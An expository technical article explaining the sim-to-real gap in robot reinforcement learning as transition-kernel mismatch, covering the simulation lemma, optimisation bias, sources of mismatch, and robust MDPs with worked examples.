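# The Sim-to-Real Gap as Model Mismatch, and Robust Training as a Remedy

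## The simulator and the real environment as two transition kernels

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. For robots, the trials mostly take place in a simulator, a program that computes how the robot and its surroundings would move. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (Bao, Peng and Zhou, 2025) explains that a stable two-legged gait typically takes tens of millions of interactions to learn, which on hardware would mean months of continuous running, with falls, worn joints and a person standing by to reset the robot. So engineers train in simulation and then load the result onto the robot, where it often works less well or fails outright. They call this discrepancy the sim-to-real gap or the reality gap, a term that goes back to work on evolved robots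 in 1995. Analyzing the gap requires a common description of the simulator and the real world, usually a Markov decision process.

### Two kernels and two gaps

A Markov decision process is a decision problem that unfolds in steps. At each step the system is in some state s (for a robot, roughly the positions and velocities of its body and joints). A rule called the policy, π, picks an action a, possibly at random. The system then produces a reward r(s,a) and moves to a next state s′. The transition kernel P gives the probability P(s′|s,a) of each next state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

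The return is the sum of the rewards, with each step's reward weighted by a further factor γ, the discount factor, which lies below 1:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

A policy's value is its expected discounted return from a given starting state. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, no policy can have a value above 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99. The same number sets the time scale of the problem, because a policy collects nearly all of its discounted return in about 1/(1−γ) steps, up to a logarithmic factor (Kearns and Singh, 2002, *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*).

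Now take two such processes with the same states, actions and rewards. The nominal environment, usually the simulator, has the kernel P0. The true environment, in which the policy will have to work, has the kernel P*. Model mismatch is the difference between P0 and P*, and the simplest way to measure it is total variation distance. For two distributions p and q over next states this is

½ Σ |p(s′) − q(s′)|,

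which equals the largest disagreement between p and q about the probability of any event. It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no outcome in common. If a simulated robot never falls in the next step, while the real one falls with probability 0.01 and otherwise behaves the same, the distance is 0.01.

Papers use "sim-to-real gap" for two different measures of lost return, both distinct from mismatch in the kernel. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (Da, Turnau et al., 2025) uses it for the performance drop, which is a policy's return in the simulator minus the same policy's return in reality. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and Jin, 2021) uses it for the shortfall, which is the best return any policy could achieve in reality minus what the transferred policy achieves there. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline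 Domain Randomization* (2025) follows the second usage. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2026) reserves "reality gap" for the difference between the environments themselves and uses "performance gap" for the absolute size of the performance drop.

A policy can have a large performance drop and no shortfall, or the reverse. A robot that has learned to stand still may earn the same low reward in simulation and in reality, so its drop is zero while its shortfall is large. On a real floor so slippery that every gait suffers, even the best possible policy may lose half its simulated return, so its drop is large and its shortfall is zero. Aljalbout and colleagues write the objective of sim-to-real transfer as minimising the performance gap, and taken literally, the robot that stands still meets that objective. The shortfall is closer to what a user cares about, but calculating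 it requires the best achievable real return, which nobody knows for a real robot. Experiments therefore tend to report the drop, or simply the real success rate.

### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma is the standard bound on how much return can be lost to a given mismatch. Kearns and Singh introduced it for a somewhat different purpose. Their learner explores an unknown environment and builds a model of it from experience, and they needed to know how accurate the model must be before a plan made in it is any good. Their original condition limited the error in each transition probability separately. The form now in use limits the error in the whole next-state distribution, a change that *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) traces to a 2003 paper.

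In that form the lemma runs as follows. Let all rewards lie in [0,1], and let the total variation distance between P0 and P* be at most e at every state and action. Then for any policy and any starting state, the value changes between the two environments by at most

γe/(1−γ)².

The proof is short. Fix a policy, and write V0(s) and V*(s) for its value from state s in the nominal and the true environment. Write P0(s′|s) and P*(s′|s) for the kernels averaged over the actions the policy might pick in s. Averaging cannot push two distributions further apart, so their distance is still at most e. The value of a state is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the system goes next:

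V0(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P0(s′|s) V0(s′)

V*(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P*(s′|s) V*(s′)

Subtract the second line from the first. The rewards cancel. Then add and subtract the mixed term γ Σ P*(s′|s) V0(s′), which splits the difference in two:

V0(s) − V*(s) = γ Σ [P0(s′|s) − P*(s′|s)] V0(s′) + γ Σ P*(s′|s) [V0(s′) − V*(s′)]

The first sum compares the average of a single function, V0, under two distributions. V0 never leaves the range from 0 to 1/(1−γ), and shifting a share e of the probability can move an average by at most e times the width of that range. So the first part is at most γe/(1−γ). The second sum is an average of the very difference in question, one step later. Call the largest such difference over all states Δ; the second part is then at most γΔ. Together,

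Δ ≤ γe/(1−γ) + γΔ,

and solving for Δ gives the lemma. One factor of 1/(1−γ) reflects how much a single wrong transition can cost, since it may forfeit everything that would have come after it. The other reflects how many steps there are in which a wrong transition can happen.

With γ = 0.99 and e = 0.01, the bound is 0.99 × 0.01 / 0.0001 = 99, out of a maximum of 100. Under the lemma, even a simulator that is 99 per cent right at every step therefore comes with almost no guarantee, since a policy worth 100 in simulation could be worth 1 in reality.

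A small error in the simulator's transition probabilities can cut a policy's return by about half. Suppose a robot earns 1 for every step it stays upright, with a discount factor of 0.99. In the simulator it never falls, so its value is 100. In reality it falls with probability 0.01 at each step, cannot get up, and earns nothing from then on. Its real value V satisfies V = 1 + 0.99 × 0.99 × V, so V = 1/(1 − 0.9801), or about 50.25. The robot loses about 49.75 to an error that would go unnoticed in 99 out of 100 single-step tests.

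Lobel and Parr prove that this is as bad as it gets. They use the same two-state construction to show that their improved bound,

1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−e)),

cannot be lowered any further. (They state it for the summed absolute difference between the distributions, which is twice the total variation distance, and allow for errors in the reward as well.) The slack in the older bound comes from its recursion, which adds a fresh error of e at every step, even for the share of probability that has already gone astray. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the two distributions over states still overlap. After t steps the overlap is at least (1−e)^t. In the worst case everything outside it earns 1 per step in one environment and 0 in the other, and summing over the steps gives their formula. Its effect is that of a harsher discount factor, γ(1−e) in place of γ. With γ = 0.99 the two bounds compare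 like this:

| Error per step, e | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.75 |
| 0.02 | 198 | 66.4 |
| 0.1 | 990 | 90.8 |

The older bound is nearly exact for small errors, but just above e = 0.01 it exceeds the maximum return of 100 and so rules nothing out.

All of this concerns the performance drop of one policy. A bound on the shortfall follows with little extra work. Let π0 be the best policy in the simulator and π* the best in reality. The shortfall is the sum of three differences:

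[V*(π*) − V0(π*)] + [V0(π*) − V0(π0)] + [V0(π0) − V*(π0)]

The middle bracket is zero or negative, because π0 is the best policy in the simulator. The other two each compare a single policy across the two environments, so the lemma applies to both, and the shortfall is at most twice the bound on a value error. The last bracket is the performance drop of the policy that training selected, or how much the simulator overestimates its performance. The first is how much the simulator underestimates the best policy for the real environment. Testing the selected policy on hardware will reveal the overestimate, but it won't reveal a better gait that nobody tried because it scored badly in simulation.

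Total variation suits the falling robot but works poorly for machines that move through continuous space. If the simulator puts a foot down at exactly 10.0 centimetres and the real foot lands at exactly 10.1, the two outcomes do not overlap, so the distance is 1 and the lemma gives no useful bound, even though a millimetre may be harmless. For continuous states, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, favour measures such as the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. They also give an example of a large but harmless mismatch, in which a simulator leaves out the static on a television in the background. Its predictions of the full scene are badly wrong, yet every policy has exactly the same value in the simulator as in reality.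 A measured distance between kernels therefore predicts lost return poorly unless one also knows which errors affect the task.

### Why optimisation makes the gap worse

The lemma uses the worst-case error e over all states and actions, including those a policy never visits. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) contains a version that replaces e with the average error over the states and actions the policy visits in the simulator, with a constant twice as large. Errors in regions the policy never enters then do not affect the bound. But training changes which states the policy visits. Even if a simulator closely matches recordings of an old, clumsy controller, the comparison may reveal very little about its accuracy at the speeds and joint angles that a better controller will reach. Dann and colleagues note that a learned simulator can be 99 per cent accurate on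 average and still be wrong about one crucial transition, which an optimiser will find and use repeatedly.

Choosing the policy with the highest simulated score would tend to overestimate its real performance even if the simulator's errors were purely random. Suppose a hundred candidate policies would each earn 50 in reality, and each simulated score has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and a standard deviation of 5. The highest simulated score will be about 62.5, but that policy will still earn 50 in reality. With ten thousand candidates, the highest score will be about 69, so the gap grows as the search covers more policies.

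Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this effect the simulation optimisation bias and define it for training on several simulators at once. Let ξ stand for the physical parameters of a simulator (masses, friction coefficients, time delays), which follow some probability distribution, and let J(θ,ξ) be the return in that simulator of a policy with parameters θ. The designer draws n simulators and picks the θ with the highest average return over them, Ĵₙ(θ). The bias is the expected score of that winner minus the best expected return over the whole distribution:

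E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] − max E[J(θ,ξ)] ≥ 0

The bias cannot be negative. For any n sampled simulators, the θ that performs best on them scores at least as well there as the truly best θ does, and the truly best θ's average score over draws equals its true expected return. Muratore and colleagues illustrate the formula with a catapult passenger who is on either Mars or Venus, does not know which, and wants to fly as low as possible. If the passenger sets the spring by optimising over 30 sampled planets, the bias is about 0.9 metres of height, and it shrinks as the sample grows.

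That last property depends on the real system coming from the same distribution as the simulators. When all the simulators share a mistake, such as a perfectly rigid floor, drawing more of them does not help. The mathematics of the bias covers overfitting to a finite sample of simulators, but the exploitation that roboticists complain about mostly comes from shared mistakes. According to the review *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021), Koos and colleagues suggested in 2010 that the fittest solutions in simulation often rely on phenomena that the simulator models poorly.

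Muratore and colleagues also tested policies on two physical balancing devices: a tilting plate that must keep a ball at its centre, and a motorised cart that must keep a pole upright. Policies trained on a single nominal model solved both tasks in simulation, but on the real devices they failed in all but two trials with the ball and in every trial with the pole. The experiment does not show that exploitation was the cause, since a policy trained with only one value of friction may fail at another without having exploited the simulator.

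### Where the mismatch comes from

In robotics, the mismatch between simulation and reality often arises at contacts. Real materials deform under pressure, and a contact can suddenly stick, slip or break. To keep the computation fast, simulators treat contacts as points, simplify the law of friction, or put a stiff spring and a damper between the two surfaces. Aljalbout and colleagues list the resulting artefacts, including spurious internal forces and unstable grasps. Bao and colleagues explain that for walking robots, small errors in stiffness or friction change the forces from the ground and the timing of the gait, which can be enough to make a robot fall under a policy that walked well in simulation. Friction is also hard to model because it varies with sliding speed and changes with moisture and wear. Soft ground takes a lot of computation to simulate, so policies are often trained on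 hard, flat surfaces and can fail on carpet or grass.

Other errors are in the description of the robot. The equations of motion depend on its mass, centre of mass and inertia, and the values in the design files never exactly match those of the built robot. The simulator models links as rigid bodies, but real links bend and vibrate, and real joints have play.

Many simulators also assume that a motor delivers the commanded torque at once. In a real motor, torque is proportional to current, which takes time to build up against the resistance and inductance of the windings and the voltage that the spinning motor generates. Bao and colleagues describe the result as a low-pass filter, which delays and weakens fast changes in the command. A policy trained without this filter tends to be too aggressive or badly timed. Gears add friction and backlash, and the manufacturer's firmware may clip or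 smooth commands in ways the user cannot inspect. Sensors, communication, computation and power electronics all add delay. The power electronics alone add hundreds of microseconds, according to Aljalbout and colleagues.

Even a simulator with perfect equations would have to solve them numerically, in discrete time steps. The step size and integration method affect the outcome of impacts and whether simulated energy stays constant. Small errors also accumulate over long tasks. Shorter steps reduce the error but slow training.

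### Gaps that are not kernel errors on the same states

So far we have assumed that P0 and P* have the same states and rewards, and that the policy has direct access to the state. Real systems violate each of these assumptions.

Sensing is the most familiar case. In simulation, a policy can read the exact speed of the robot's body, while on hardware it gets an estimate from motion sensors and joint encoders, with noise, drift and occasional dropouts. Even if the physics is identical, the policy will act differently because it receives a different input in the same state. Aljalbout and colleagues therefore use a partially observable Markov decision process, which supplements the transition kernel with the probability of each observation given the state, and they measure the perception gap separately from the dynamics gap.

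Rewards can differ too. A simulated reward may depend on exact collision data that no real sensor supplies. The full version of the simulation lemma accounts for this by adding the largest per-step reward error, divided by (1−γ), to the bound. When γ = 0.99, a reward error of 0.01 per step adds 1 to the bound, while a transition error of 0.01 can add nearly 50. The transition error can add more because it can change the rest of the episode, whereas a reward error affects only the reward at that step.

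State variables that the simulator lacks are harder to deal with. Torque depends on battery voltage, which depends on the load, the temperature and the age of the cells. Motor heating and wear also change the dynamics. If the simulator's state contains only positions and velocities, the same state and action lead to one distribution over next states with a fresh battery and another with a weak one. There is then no single true kernel P* over those states to compare the simulator with. Averaging over battery conditions would give a single kernel, but it would depend on how hard the policy had been driving the motors, and it would not capture that a weak battery stays weak for the rest of the run.

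The way out is to enlarge the state, and delay shows how. Suppose each command takes effect k steps after the policy issues it. At 50 commands a second, a delay of 40 milliseconds makes k = 2. The next state then depends on the current state and on a command from k steps ago, which breaks the Markov assumption. Now define a larger state that includes the commands still in the queue:

x = (s, aₜ₋ₖ, …, aₜ₋₁)

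At each step the oldest command in the queue acts on s through the ordinary kernel, the others move up one place, and the new command joins at the end. The next x depends only on the current x and the new command, so the Markov property holds again. A simulator without delay can use the same enlarged state, except that the newest command acts immediately. Both environments now have kernels on the same states, so the delay is an ordinary difference between P0 and P*. That difference may be large, with a total variation distance close to 1 wherever the old command and the new one would send the robot to different places. The policy also needs a record of its last k commands, because they are part of the state.

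The state can include battery charge and motor temperature in the same way, provided we can specify how they change over time. The policy usually does not observe them and has to infer them from how the robot has recently responded.

### Responses to the mismatch

Bao and colleagues sort the remedies by when they apply. Before training, engineers can improve the model by fitting the simulator's parameters to measurements of the real robot (system identification), or by learning a correction from real data and adding it to the simulator's predictions (a residual model). During training, they can make the policy robust by optimising it against the worst kernel in a set of plausible ones (an uncertainty set), or by training it on many simulators with randomly drawn parameters (domain randomization). After deployment, the policy can adapt, for instance by estimating friction or payload from the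 last few moments of motion, though a controller that keeps changing is difficult to verify. Engineers usually combine these remedies, because a better-calibrated simulator leaves less uncertainty for the policy to withstand, which lets the policy be less cautious. Aljalbout and colleagues consider an exact copy of the real dynamics unattainable in practice, and unnecessary as long as the policy tolerates the remaining differences.

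## Robust Markov decision processes: planning for the worst kernel in a set

A robust Markov decision process, or robust MDP, keeps the states, actions and rewards of the simulator but replaces its single kernel P0 with a set of kernels, U, made up of P0 and others near it. A policy then has many values, one for each kernel in the set, and the designer judges it by the lowest. The aim is to find the policy whose lowest value is highest:

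max over π of [ min over P in U of V_P(π) ]

Here V_P(π) is the expected discounted return of policy π when transitions follow P, and U is the uncertainty set, whose size is called the radius. The simulation lemma only bounds how much a finished policy can lose to a given mismatch. A robust MDP includes the mismatch in the objective, so the planner can trade some simulated return for a policy that loses less when the kernel changes.

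### From estimation error to simulator error

The idea predates its use in robotics by decades. Satia and Lave (1973), in *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities*, treated the choice of a policy as a game against an opponent who picks the transition probabilities. They adapted policy iteration, an algorithm that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, to this max-min problem and to the optimistic max-max one, and also studied a Bayesian version. *Markov decision processes with imprecise transition probabilities* (1994) constrained the unknown distribution for each state and action with a finite list of linear inequalities, such as upper and lower limits on each probability.

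Two groups developed the theory in its present form at the same time. Iyengar circulated *Robust dynamic programming* as a technical report (Iyengar, 2002), and the journal version (Iyengar, 2005) appeared in the same year as *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2005). Both groups worried that people estimate transition probabilities from limited data and then plan as if the estimates were exact, although the best plan can be very sensitive to small errors in them. Neither group was concerned with simulators.

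Both therefore wanted sets with a statistical meaning. In a shorter version of their work, *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui argue that separate intervals for each probability represent sampling error poorly and lead to very conservative policies. They use confidence regions instead. After n observed transitions from a given state and action, the set contains every distribution that fits the observed frequencies well enough, and at a fixed level of confidence its radius shrinks roughly as 1/n. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) likewise use an observed history to build a region that contains the unknown parameters with a chosen probability, then look for the policy with the best worst case over that region.

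The same mathematics applies if P0 is a simulator. Panaganti and Kalathil (2022), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, motivate robust MDPs by the mismatch between a simulated mobile robot and the real one in friction, mass, sensor noise and action delay. They assume that the real kernel lies somewhere in a set around the simulator's. This set has to cover the simulator's modelling error, which, unlike sampling error, doesn't shrink with more simulated data. If the simulator's friction is wrong, more samples only give a more precise estimate of the wrong kernel, so the radius has to come from knowledge of the real system.

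Panaganti and Kalathil also give a formal reason to plan robustly. They construct a problem with two possible kernels in which the optimal policy for the nominal kernel has a worst-case value c/(1−γ) lower than the robust policy's, for some positive constant c. Since no value can exceed 1/(1−γ), the loss is of the same order as the whole range of returns. This proves that ignoring the mismatch can be disastrous, but not that it usually is.

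### Rectangular sets

Most papers limit the error for each state and action separately. For a distance D and a radius ρ, let

U(s,a) = { p : D(p, P0(·|s,a)) ≤ ρ }

be the set of allowed distributions over next states. U then contains every kernel that one can assemble by picking one member of U(s,a) for each pair. Such a set is (s,a)-rectangular. A rectangle in the plane has the same structure, since it consists of all points (x,y) with x from one interval and y from another, and the choice of x does not restrict the choice of y. Iyengar took the term from the economists Epstein and Schneider, and describes the property as a form of independence. If an imagined adversary picks the kernel, its choice at one state and action leaves it just as free everywhere else.

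Physical errors are rarely independent in this way. Suppose a robot has to go down one ramp and up another. On a slippery floor it collects a reward of 5 on the way down and 1 on the way up, and on a rough floor it collects 1 on the way down and 5 on the way up. If both ramps have the same floor, the total is 6. A rectangular set that allows both kinds of floor on both ramps also contains a kernel that is rough going down and slippery going up, which gives a total of only 2. The planner will optimize for that kernel even if the two ramps always have the same floor.

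An s-rectangular set requires independence only between states. For each state, it specifies which combinations of distributions the actions can have, for instance by limiting their total error. Every (s,a)-rectangular set is also s-rectangular, but the reverse does not hold.

The distinction affects whether a policy can gain by acting at random. Suppose a robot faces two doors and gets a reward of 1 for getting through. An adversary who knows the robot's policy, but not the outcomes of its coin tosses, can jam exactly one door. A robot that always picks the same door gets 0, while one that tosses a coin gets ½ on average. The adversary's set of kernels is s-rectangular but not (s,a)-rectangular, because the two actions' distributions depend on each other. In the smallest (s,a)-rectangular set that contains it, the adversary can jam both doors, so tossing a coin doesn't help. Iyengar proves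 that with (s,a)-rectangular sets the planner can always restrict itself to deterministic policies.

### The robust Bellman equation

Rectangularity makes it possible to solve the problem one step at a time. Let Vₙ(s) be the best worst-case return from state s with n steps to go, and let V₀ = 0. Suppose the policy takes action a in s. The adversary picks a distribution p from U(s,a), and then the kernels for the remaining steps. The return is

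r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′) W(s′),

where W(s′) is the return from s′ under those later kernels. The choice of p does not restrict the later choices, and the weights p(s′) are never negative. So whatever p is, the adversary does best by making each W(s′) as low as possible. The minimum over the entire future therefore splits into a minimum over p now and separate minima later. The policy, for its part, does best by making the worst case from each s′ as good as possible. Together these give

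Vₙ(s) = max over a of { r(s,a) + γ min over p in U(s,a) of Σ p(s′) Vₙ₋₁(s′) }.

With no time limit, the same function V appears on both sides:

V(s) = max over a of { r(s,a) + γ min over p in U(s,a) of Σ p(s′) V(s′) }

This is the robust Bellman equation, which reduces to the ordinary Bellman equation when U(s,a) contains only the simulator's distribution. For s-rectangular sets, the maximum is over probability distributions on actions, and the adversary chooses the transition distributions for all actions jointly to minimise the resulting average.

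Iyengar complained that Nilim and El Ghaoui had used the recursion without discussing the structure it needs. Their shorter paper does define a set of whole transition matrices for each action and then treats each row of the matrix separately. Treating the rows separately is exact only if they can vary independently. Otherwise the recursion solves the problem for a larger set, and the result is more pessimistic than the original set requires.

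The derivation also lets the adversary pick a different p each time the system returns to the same state and action. A real floor does not change like that between visits, but the assumption adds no pessimism if the policy depends only on the current state. Iyengar proves that such a policy has the same worst-case value whether the kernel is fixed or can change. The worst p for a given state and action depends only on V, which is the same on every visit, so the adversary gains nothing by changing its choice.

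The robust policy is an ordinary optimal policy for one particular kernel in U, formed by combining the minimising p for each state and action. V satisfies the ordinary Bellman equation for that kernel, so even a policy designed with full knowledge of the kernel could not achieve more than V there. Hence a policy that uses past observations to identify the kernel cannot raise the worst-case value. It may do much better under the other kernels, but the max-min criterion counts only the worst case.

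### Why repeated updates converge

The operator T takes any function V and computes the right-hand side of the robust Bellman equation. T is a contraction, which means that applying it to any two functions shrinks the distance between them to at most γ times what it was.

To see why, let V and W differ by at most d in any state. Fix a state s and action a, and let q be the distribution in U(s,a) that minimises the average of W. The minimum average of V is at most its average under q, which is at most d above the average of W under q. So the minimum for V exceeds the minimum for W by at most d. The same argument works with V and W swapped, so the two minima differ by at most d. Multiplying by γ reduces this bound to γd, and taking the maximum over actions cannot increase it, so T(V) and T(W) differ by at most γd.

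A contraction of this kind has exactly one fixed point, so the robust Bellman equation has exactly one solution, and repeated application of T converges to it from any starting V. Robust value iteration applies T repeatedly, starting from V = 0. In each sweep, for every state and action, it finds the worst distribution in U(s,a) for the current V and computes the reward plus γ times the average of V under that distribution. The new V(s) is the highest of these values over the actions. The algorithm stops when a sweep hardly changes V, and the policy picks the maximising action in each state.

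With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the initial error is at most 100, and 688 sweeps bring it below 0.1. The ordinary algorithm has the same guaranteed rate, and the robust version adds only the work of searching for the worst distribution.

Nilim and El Ghaoui describe that extra computation as practically nil, but Iyengar measured a larger difference. On random problems with 500 states, 10 actions and γ = 0.9, robust and ordinary value iteration both needed about 150 sweeps, but the robust version took almost twice as long, 8.8 seconds against 4.7 at the highest confidence level. With 2,000 states it took 650 seconds against 136. Iyengar warns that neither program was optimised. Even a fivefold slowdown would matter little for a problem of this size, but robots pose a greater difficulty because their states cannot be listed in a table.

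### Finding the worst distribution

With total variation, the inner minimisation has a simple solution. Moving probability m from one outcome to the least valuable one lowers the expected value by m times the difference between their values. The adversary can move a total of ρ, so it takes probability from the best outcome first, then from the next best, and puts all of it on the worst.

Suppose the next state is worth 10, 6 or 0, and the simulator gives these outcomes probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The nominal average is 4.6. With ρ = 0.2, the adversary moves 0.1 from the outcome worth 10 and 0.1 from the outcome worth 6 to the outcome worth 0. The probabilities become 0, 0.5 and 0.5, and the average falls to 3. The main computation is sorting the outcomes by value.

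An equivalent formula, which Panaganti and Kalathil take from Iyengar in a slightly different notation, replaces the search over distributions with a search over a single number α:

max over α of { Σ P0(s′|s,a) min(V(s′), α) − ρ (α − V_min) }

V_min is the lowest value of any state, and α is a cap on the values that must be at least V_min. In the example, the best cap is 6. The capped average is 0.7 × 6 = 4.2, and subtracting 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 gives 3 again.

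A total variation set includes kernels that shift probability to any state, even states the simulator never reaches from s. The earlier robot never falls in simulation, but under the worst kernel with ρ = 0.01 it falls with probability 0.01 at each step, so its robust value is 50.25 instead of 100.

In some problems this freedom makes the robust policy less useful than its name suggests. Suppose the simulator is deterministic, so that action a in state s always leads to s′, and the state space includes a permanent failure state worth 0. The inner minimum is then (1−ρ)V(s′) for every action, and the robust Bellman equation becomes the ordinary one with discount factor γ(1−ρ). The robust policy is therefore just more short-sighted. The robust objective gives no reason to keep away from a ledge, because the adversary can send the agent to the failure state with the same probability on open ground.

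Kullback-Leibler divergence behaves differently. For distributions p and q it is

D(p‖q) = Σ p(s′) log [p(s′)/q(s′)],

and it is infinite if p gives any probability to an outcome that q rules out. A Kullback-Leibler set around the simulator's distribution q can therefore make rare outcomes more common but cannot introduce new ones. For the robot that never falls in simulation, such a set offers no protection against falling, however large its radius.

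To find the worst distribution in the set, attach a price β > 0 to the divergence and minimise

Σ p(s′) V(s′) + β [D(p‖q) − ρ]

over all probability distributions p. Setting the derivative to zero shows that p(s′) must be proportional to q(s′) exp(−V(s′)/β). The worst distribution is thus the simulator's own, tilted exponentially towards low values, and a lower price tilts it further. Substituting it back leaves a problem in one unknown, the dual form:

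max over β ≥ 0 of { −β log Σ q(s′) exp(−V(s′)/β) − βρ }

(At β = 0, the expression is defined as its limit, the lowest value among the outcomes with positive probability under q.) The function in braces is concave in β, so a computer can find its maximum by repeatedly halving an interval. Iyengar uses this method, as do Nilim and El Ghaoui.

### A short path and a long path

A robot can take a short path that pays 10, or 0 if it slips, or a long path that pays 8, or 6 if it slips. In the simulator the slip probability is 0.05 on both. The nominal values are

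short: 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 0 = 9.5

long: 0.95 × 8 + 0.05 × 6 = 7.9

so ordinary planning takes the short path. Now allow the outcome probabilities on each path to differ from the simulator's by a total variation distance of up to ρ. The worst case raises the slip probability to 0.05 + ρ. Each unit of probability that moves costs 10 on the short path and 2 on the long one, so the worst-case values are 9.5 − 10ρ and 7.9 − 2ρ.

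| Radius ρ | Worst slip probability | Short path | Long path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 9.5 | 7.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 8.5 | 7.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.35 | 6.5 | 7.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 4.5 | 6.9 |

The robust choice changes at ρ = 0.2. With a Kullback-Leibler set, it changes at the same slip probability, 0.25, which corresponds to a radius of about 0.225 if the logarithm is natural.

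At ρ = 0.3 the designer chooses the long path. If the simulator is right, the long path's expected return is 1.6 lower than the short path's. If the real slip probability is 0.35, it is 0.8 higher. The long path can be worse even when the simulator is wrong. For example, at a real slip probability of 0.2, four times the simulated one, the short path has an expected return of 8 and the long path 7.6.

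The calculation assumes that a slip on the long path still gives a reward of 6. If the set lets probability move to any reward in the problem, the adversary can make the long path give 0 as well. Its worst-case value is then 7.9 − 8ρ, and the choice doesn't change until ρ = 0.8. So the designer has to decide both which outcomes are possible on each path and how large the error may be. Here, the choice of outcomes changes the switching point by a factor of four.

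Iyengar measured the same trade-off on larger problems. He generated random optimal stopping problems, in which a decision maker watches a system change state and chooses when to stop and collect a reward. He estimated the transition probabilities from simulated data and built Kullback-Leibler sets around the estimates. At a 95 per cent confidence level, the robust policy earned about 15 per cent less than the ordinary one under the estimated probabilities, but its worst-case value was more than two and a half times as high. He suggests that the two policies differ in only a few critical states. The worst-case comparison is bound to favour the robust policy, however, because it uses the sets that policy was optimised for.

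Panaganti and Kalathil instead changed the environment and counted successes. In one test, a gambler bets on coin tosses until he has 100 dollars or runs out of money. They planned for a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6, using a total variation radius of 0.4 for one of the robust policies, and then tested the policies with less favourable coins. The ordinary policy's success rate fell drastically, and the robust policy consistently did better. The radius of 0.4 includes coins with a heads probability as low as 0.2, so the theory covers these test conditions.

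### Penalising departure from the simulator

A hard limit on the error treats a kernel just inside the radius as fully possible and one just outside as impossible. The regularised robust MDP has no limit and charges the adversary for departing from P0. Gu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Regularized Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes with Linear Function Approximation*, trace this variant to work from 2023 and 2024. With a price σ per unit of distance, the equation becomes

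V(s) = max over a of { r(s,a) + γ min over all p of [ Σ p(s′) V(s′) + σ D(p, P0(·|s,a)) ] }.

The adversary can now choose any distribution, but a penalty for departing from the simulator is added to the policy's score. The more heavily departures are penalized, the closer the adversary's choice stays to the simulator.

With a total variation penalty, moving a unit of probability from s′ to the worst state adds a penalty of σ and lowers the average by V(s′) − V_min. The adversary therefore moves all the probability from states with values above V_min + σ and leaves the rest in place. The inner minimum is then the simulator's average with every value capped at V_min + σ. With a Kullback-Leibler penalty, the inner minimum is the dual expression above with β fixed at σ and the βρ term removed, so no search over β is needed.

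In the two-path problem, again with slips that yield 0 on the short path and 6 on the long path, the adversary gains nothing by causing slips when the penalty σ is above 10, so the values stay at 9.5 and 7.9. Below 10, the short path's value is 0.95σ. The long path's value stays at 7.9 as long as σ is at least 2, because a slip there lowers the return by only 2. The choice therefore switches to the long path when σ falls below about 8.3, where 0.95σ = 7.9. With a bounded set, the adversary moves the same share of probability on both paths, whereas with the penalty it concentrates on the path where a slip does the most damage.

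### Large and continuous state spaces

A robot's joint angles and velocities vary continuously, so the value function has to be an approximation, usually a neural network. Fitted Q-iteration is a standard way to train one. It uses recorded transitions to learn Q(s,a), the value of taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. In each round it computes a target for every transition, the reward plus γ times the highest Q-value in the next state, and fits the network to these targets.

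The robust version needs the worst average over U(s,a), and a record with a single next state does not reveal it. One cannot sort outcomes and shift probability between them after seeing only one of them. The formula with the cap α gets around this, because it contains only an average under P0, which the simulator's own transitions can estimate. Robust fitted Q-iteration works roughly as follows. It lets a second network g(s,a) supply the cap for each state and action, and trains g to maximise the average over the data of

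min(V(s′), g(s,a)) − ρ (g(s,a) − V_min),

where V(s′) is the highest current Q-value in s′. It then fits Q to the reward plus γ times this expression, and repeats both steps. If the problem has a failure state worth 0, V_min is simply 0. An imperfect g errs on the safe side, since every cap gives a value at or below the true minimum. Errors in the fit of Q have no such preferred direction. Ramesh, Sessa and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Large State Spaces*, describe work by Panaganti and others that learns robust Q-functions with function approximation from a fixed set of data recorded in the nominal environment.

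Ramesh and colleagues try to make fewer calls to a computationally demanding simulator. They assume that the next state is a smooth function of the current state and action plus Gaussian noise. Their algorithm learns this function with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates its own uncertainty, and queries the simulator where that uncertainty is greatest. A separate method can then compute a robust policy from the learned model. The noise also reduces a problem with continuous states, where two exact predictions that differ even slightly have a total variation distance of 1. If the simulated foot position has a random error with a standard deviation of one millimetre, shifting its mean by one millimetre gives a Kullback-Leibler divergence of only 0.5.

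Taking the highest Q-value is itself difficult when the actions are continuous, such as motor torques. Gu and colleagues therefore update a policy gradually. They subtract a penalty for departing from a reference policy π_ref, which might be an existing controller that is known to be safe. The best policy for a given Q then has the form

π(a|s) proportional to π_ref(a|s) exp(ηQ(s,a)),

where a larger η means a weaker penalty. This regularisation of the policy is separate from the treatment of the kernel, and the paper combines it with both the bounded set and the penalised version.

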